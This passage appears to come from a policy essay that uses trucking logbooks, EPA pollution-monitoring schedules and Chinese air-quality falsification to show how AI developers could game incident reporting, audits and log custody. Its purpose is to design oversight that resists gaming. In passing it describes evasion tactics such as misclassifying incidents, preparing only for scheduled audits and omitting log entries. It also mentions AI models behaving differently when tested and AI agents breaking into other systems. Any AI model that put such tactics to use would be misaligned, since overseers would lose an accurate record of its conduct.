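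This is probably because most of these drivers earn more when they cover more miles. Suppose a driver used to cover 660 miles by driving for 12 hours at 55 miles an hour and writing 11 hours in his logbook. If the device holds him to 11 hours, he has to average 60 miles an hour to earn the same money. He may then be driving more dangerously, even though his log is now accurate and legal.

An analyst quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* disputes the study's finding on speeding. He found that speeding violations across the industry fell dramatically after strict enforcement began in April 2018, and he credits tracking systems that show managers how fast their trucks are going. Both findings could be true, since he looked at the whole industry and the study compared small companies with large ones. A driver who owns his only truck has no manager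 to read the speed data. The study also covers less than nine months after the mandate, so it can't show whether small companies improved later.

In the truck case, drivers improved what the regulator measured in ways that worked against its goal. An AI developer could do the same by classifying incidents narrowly. If it records an agent's break-in as a configuration error, its incident count falls while its agents behave as before. Response times are just as easy to game. If a regulator graded developers on whether staff resolved alerts within 30 minutes, staff could meet the target by dismissing doubtful alerts. A company that rarely searches its records can also meet every deadline that starts when it discovers an incident.

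### Cleaner air on the days that count

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in the air and penalises whole counties that exceed the limit. Local factories then face stricter permits, and the county can lose federal money for roads. Monitoring sites usually measure particles by collecting a filter and having it analysed in a laboratory, so the EPA lets many sites measure only every sixth day. It publishes the calendar of monitored days before each year begins.

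Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored days with pollution on the other five days of the cycle around 1,193 of these sites. Few other influences on air quality follow a six-day cycle, so any regular difference probably comes from the monitoring schedule. The satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, about the same as the average difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean.

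Two comparisons support Zou's interpretation. There was no gap around sites that measured every day. When 490 of the sites closed, the gap there disappeared because pollution rose on the formerly monitored days. When a county was at risk of failing, polluters had apparently been cutting back for one day at a time.

It is less clear who organised the cuts. Factories rarely see the previous month's readings, but local governments do, and they can issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that these warnings were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. This suggests some local governments were involved, though the increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data.

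An AI developer that knows its auditor comes every January could prepare in a similar way. In December it could put more staff on alert duty, postpone its riskiest tests and clear its backlog of unread alerts. Some of this would be a real improvement, just as the air was cleaner on monitored days, but the auditor would overestimate how careful the company was the rest of the year. If developers behave like the counties, those most likely to fail will prepare the most, so their audits, which matter most, will be the least accurate. AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

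### Officials who reported their own pollution

In China, local officials used to collect air-quality readings and send them to the central government, which took environmental results into account when it promoted officials. They could omit the most polluted hours or report a lower number. In 2012 and 2013, the central government connected the monitoring stations to a network that sent it readings in real time. The instruments for measuring PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) stayed the same, so a sudden jump in the readings would indicate that officials had been under-reporting pollution.

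Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and after monitoring was automated. Reported PM10 rose immediately by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after automation, but satellite readings showed no such jump. Officials had therefore been leaving out roughly a third of the pollution. *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), the American Economic Association's summary of the published version, gives a slightly smaller increase of about 30%. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and found that they held up under other statistical choices.

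The distortion was larger where the incentive was stronger. PM10 nearly always determined the pollution index on which the central government judged cities. Reported levels of two other pollutants, which mattered less for the index, rose by only 6% or by no significant amount. The jump in reported PM10 was statistically significant in 33 of the 74 cities that the researchers could study individually, and it was larger in poorer and more polluted cities. The public had also lacked information it needed. Online searches for face masks roughly tripled after monitoring was automated, although the government was also publicising pollution more by then.

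AI developers usually hold the only complete logs of their own training and test runs, so they have a similar opportunity to alter the record. A developer could do this without forging anything, by leaving a set of runs out of a search, deleting logs early, or omitting the most damaging fact from a report, as Cruise did after its car dragged a pedestrian. There is no public evidence that an AI developer has falsified its logs, but outsiders would struggle to detect a missing entry without a second record for comparison. Satellites provided that record for air pollution. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, the closest equivalent is the victim's own log.

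### When silence is cheaper than disclosure

A company that discovers an incident nobody else knows about can also say nothing. In the simplest calculation, it gains by staying silent if:

cost of disclosure > chance of discovery × penalty

Suppose a company that fails to disclose has a 20% chance of being caught and fined $1 million, the maximum for a first violation in California and New York. The expected fine is $200,000. If disclosure would cost the company $2 million in legal fees and lost contracts, staying silent saves it $1.8 million on average.

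But a company whose concealment is discovered pays more than the fine. It usually still bears the ordinary costs of disclosure, and the concealment may bring further lawsuits and drive away customers. The table adds these costs one at a time and compares the total with the $2 million cost of disclosure. All the amounts except the $1 million fine are invented.

| Situation | Chance of discovery | Cost if discovered | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
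|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | 20% | $1 million | $0.2 million | Silence |
| Plus the ordinary costs of disclosure, $2 million | 20% | $3 million | $0.6 million | Silence |
| Plus lawsuits and lost trust from the concealment, $4 million | 20% | $7 million | $1.4 million | Silence |
| Same costs, but whistleblowers make discovery likelier | 50% | $7 million | $3.5 million | Disclosure |
| Same costs, no whistleblowers, but a $10 million fine | 20% | $16 million | $3.2 million | Disclosure |

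When the costs of lawsuits and lost trust are included, disclosure becomes cheaper than concealment once the chance of discovery exceeds about 29%. If the chance stays at 20%, the fine has to exceed $4 million. Legislators can therefore make disclosure the cheaper choice either by protecting whistleblowers, which raises the chance of discovery, or by raising the fine.

A $1 million fine may hardly matter to a large developer. If disclosure would cost it $50 million, for example by delaying a new model, silence would be more expensive only if the chance of discovery exceeded 91%. A fine linked to revenue works better for companies of this size. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, and a 20% chance of paying it is an expected cost of $120 million.

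The calculation leaves out any benefit from disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic may have expected to gain trust when they disclosed their 2026 incidents, or may have thought it was the right thing to do.

Larger fines for concealment don't affect a company that never looks for incidents. If searching old records costs $1 million and would uncover the $2 million incident, a company that searches and discloses pays $3 million. If it doesn't search, an outsider has a 20% chance of finding the incident. The company would then pay the ordinary $2 million but no fine for concealment, because it knew of nothing to report. Its expected cost is $400,000, however large the fine for concealment is.

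A rule can change this result by penalising companies that fail to search. It could also treat a company as knowing whatever its own servers have recorded, which is one way to read the federal order on automated-car crashes.

### More frequent checks and surprise checks

None of the countermeasures to gaming appears to have had a controlled test on AI developers, so the evidence comes from other fields. Zou's results support more frequent checks. Around sites that measured every third day instead of every sixth, the pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou still detected a response at some of them. Daily monitoring costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day, according to EPA figures from 1993. Switching all of the roughly 600 six-day sites to daily monitoring would add about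 $12 million to a national budget of $48 million.

Zou did not test surprise checks, because the EPA had chosen a fixed calendar to avoid the administrative cost of a random one. The evidence from Gujarat is mixed. Auditors there reported more truthfully under a package of reforms that included unannounced re-measurement of some plants. But in a later experiment (Duflo and colleagues, 2018), extra inspections of randomly chosen plants improved compliance only slightly. The regulator was better at finding the worst polluters when it chose which plants to inspect.

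For AI developers, the easiest surprise check would use old records. An auditor who arrives in January could pick ten dates at random from the past year and read every alert from those days. The company couldn't go back and improve its conduct on those dates, but the check would work only if the company also couldn't alter the logs.

### Who should hold the logs

China's automation of air quality monitoring is strong evidence that a record becomes more accurate when the monitored party loses control of it. But the new custodian can be won over too. Some cities sprayed water near the sensors, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the equipment. In response, the central government handed the stations in 2016 to six private firms, which it selected and paid itself.

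The cities responded by offering those firms other work. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities became 16.6 percentage points more likely to have given their own monitoring firm a contract, from a base of 12.5%. After such a contract, the firm's stations reported less pollution, but satellite readings did not change. The researchers roughly estimate that, in the cities where this collusion occurred, it undid 65% to 130% of any improvement from the reform.

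The American truck regulator had a similar problem with the companies that sell electronic logging devices. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the regulator listed devices as approved without testing them or verifying the sellers' claims. Some sellers then called trucking companies and offered to help them cheat, according to CCJ's *FMCSA overhauls ELD vetting after logs-tampering craze*. The regulator has since tightened its vetting.

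An independent custodian of AI logs would therefore need to have no other business with the developer. This would be hard to arrange because the cloud companies best equipped to store the logs also sell developers their computing power. Under a cheaper proposal, the developer would keep its logs and send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of them every day. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole file, and it no longer matches the file if anyone later changes an entry. The regulator would learn nothing about the contents until it asked for the file. It would still have no way to detect from the fingerprint that the developer had left an event out of the log.

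The US Acid Rain Program gives power plants a reason to avoid such gaps in their emissions data. If a plant's data fall below the required level of completeness, the programme fills in the missing readings with the plant's recent maximum. According to an interview on Resources Radio, compliance with the data rules is very high, but the interview gives no comparison to show that this rule is the reason. An AI regulator could similarly treat any unlogged hour of an agent's work as a control incident unless the developer showed otherwise.

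### Outcomes, victims and leniency

Crash records and satellite readings exposed the gaming in all three studies, which is good evidence that outcome measures can detect it. For the benefits agent that wrongly stopped payments, a regulator could count the decisions overturned on appeal. For agents that break into other systems, it could count the intrusions that outside organisations trace to AI. Both counts would miss harm that nobody noticed, and companies might start gaming an outcome measure once a penalty depended on it.

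Reports from victims, such as Hugging Face's account of the July break-in, are useful because the developer doesn't control them. But victims may not know that an AI system was involved, as with the false police tip. The case for using victims' reports as a defence against gaming rests on examples like these rather than on a measured effect. Victims could report more under a proposal to make agents identify their developer whenever they contact an outside system.

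Competition law offers some support for leniency toward firms that report promptly. In 1993, the US Justice Department strengthened its promise of immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. The economist Nathan Miller found in 2009 that discoveries of cartels rose at about that time and then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if more cartels were caught and fewer formed. But cartel members confess partly because they fear that another member will do so first. An AI developer with a secret has no fellow member to fear, although its employees could report it if the law protected them.

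Leniency would also make no difference in the worked example, where a company that reports on time pays no fine anyway. It helps only when the incident itself carries a penalty, such as a fine for breaking the company's own safety framework.
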